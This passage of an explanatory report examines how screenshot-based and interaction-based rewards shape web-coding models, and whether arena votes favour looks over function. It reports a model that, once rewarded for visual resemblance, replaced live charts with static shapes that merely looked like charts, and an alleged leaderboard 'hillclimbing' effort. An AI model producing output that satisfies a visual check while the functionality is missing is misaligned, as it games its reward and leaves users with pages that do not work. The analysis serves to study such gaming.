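Training without the interaction reward made the pages look better but work no better than before. This is the most direct evidence that a developer can improve a site's looks without improving how well it works. Training without the screenshot reward increased the number of working elements by nearly half, and the pages looked no worse.

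Xiao and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, and the interaction scores had standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.20 over five evaluations. The difference between 0.84 and 0.91 could easily be chance, but the one between 0.63 and 0.91 is probably real. The main model, with an interaction weight of 0.1, produced 1.04 working elements, more than the roughly 0.7 expected from the trend in this experiment. Longer training may explain some of the difference.

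In another variation, an AI judge scored each page's design and structure from its code, without seeing the rendered page. The smaller model's screenshot score rose by only about one point, and the larger model's didn't rise.

Rewarding looks did much more harm in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They took the base model used for AesCode-8B and trained it to make pages that resembled the reference pictures. Its score for looks rose from 44.7 to 65.7, but its score for charts and tables fell from 42.4 to 9.8. Before this training, the model drew at least one live chart (one generated from data by a charting library) for 73 of the 89 requests that called for a chart or table. Afterward it did so for 8, and for the rest it mostly drew fixed shapes that looked like charts. AesCode-8B, with its separate check on charts, drew live charts for 80.

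An arena voter would probably notice the difference only by using the dashboard, for example by hovering over a bar to see its value.

Conversely, when Gao and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the correctness score rose from 79.3 to 90.5, while the score for looks rose only from 65.9 to 66.6. In these experiments, training mostly improved whatever the reward measured. WebGen-R1 is a partial exception, because its sites worked better after training with a reward based almost entirely on looks. But it started from a model whose sites hardly worked, and it received no reward for a site that failed to build.

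The models in all three studies are small, and the best models from large laboratories have fewer obvious faults to fix. Nobody appears to have entered the looks-only version in an arena, so its gain in rating points is unknown. The runs with different weights would suit such a test because they share a starting point and differ only in what the reward covered.

### What people thought of the results

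Xiao and colleagues had three professors and seven graduate students compare pages from their trained models with pages from other models for 100 requests. The trained models won more than 55% of comparisons with two open models several times their size, and close to half of those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The result against GPT-5 comes closest to a case of a model rising in the rankings because of how its pages look. GPT-5's pages averaged 1.37 working elements and the smaller trained model's averaged 1.04, while their screenshot scores were nearly equal (81.0 and 81.9). People evidently didn't penalise the trained model much for having fewer working elements, but with 100 requests the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model was also slightly ahead on function, 1.04 to 0.92, so that result may not be due to looks.

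The same study's benchmark of 840 page requests ranked ten models almost exactly as Design Arena's voters did, with a correlation of 0.98. That ranking appears to be based on the screenshot scores. A ranking of the same models by working elements has a correlation of only 0.72 with the screenshot ranking. Votes may therefore follow looks more closely than function. However, the agent that tests the elements tries only a few and often fails, and that noise alone would weaken the correlation.

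The other human studies give less evidence about whether people notice missing function. Three front-end developers rated 101 sites for WebGen-R1, and their ratings correlated with the reward at 0.76. The developers rated both function and appeal, but Jiang and colleagues combined the scores, so the correlation could come mainly from either.

In the AesCode evaluation, 52 people completed 150 questionnaires about pictures of finished pages, without clicking on the pages themselves. They judged that AesCode-32B, the larger version, met 86.5% of content requirements, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5.5. On a seven-point scale for looks, AesCode-32B scored 0.15 points lower than GPT-5.5, a difference small enough to count as equivalent under the threshold Gao and colleagues had set in advance.

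*WebCoder* (2026), another project that trains a model to write front ends, has annotators check required content and function before appearance. But the annotators work from screenshots, including some taken during testing, so they can credit only behaviour that is visible in those images.

### Evidence of tuning for website votes

Developers train models to design better pages. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an "aesthetic-aware" web-coding expert, trained on data that starts from screenshots of good designs and includes pages screened by designers. It learns to expand a casual request into detailed instructions for style, animation and typography. The "interaction" part of its evaluation concerns how rich the feedback is when a user hovers over or clicks an element, not whether the feature works. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and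 Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a small code model in design taste.

None of this is evidence that models were trained to win votes. The work of Xiao and colleagues comes closer to such evidence, because they used the same screenshot judge in training and in a benchmark that closely tracks Design Arena. They say they built the benchmark because voting is too slow for large-scale evaluation. The smaller model still came first when they replaced GPT-5 with a different judge, so its lead wasn't only due to fitting GPT-5's scoring. Anyone who wanted to do well on Design Arena could use the same method without collecting votes.

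The most specific allegation about a laboratory concerns xAI's Grok 3. According to AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 on contractor projects meant to improve the model's position on a coding leaderboard. Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled WebDev Arena tasks. Critics called this "hillclimbing" and warned that it can fit a model too closely to a public test.

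If the account is right, xAI wanted a higher rank and paid for work toward it. But that work may not have favoured looks, since contractors could have used the same prompts to find and fix broken features. It is also unclear from the account whether the data went into a released model and whether Grok's rank rose because of it. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a special version of a model built only to win website votes.

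LMArena's chief executive responded that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing models. The company has an interest in good relations with laboratories, some of which pay it, but the point is reasonable because Arena prompts come from real people, and training on similar prompts should help a model serve them.

Training for looks is legitimate because design is often part of the request. Many of the requests used to test WebGen-R1, for example, specify colours. A laboratory that noticed its model's sites were ugly and did nothing would serve its users badly. The interaction-only run suggests that training for function needn't make pages uglier, so a laboratory can pursue both.

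A higher arena score after such training could reflect better-looking sites or better code. Presenting a gain in looks as a gain in coding would be misleading. A laboratory can find out whether the code improved by running the same functional tests on sites the model made before and after training, and it could publish the results next to the model's new rank.
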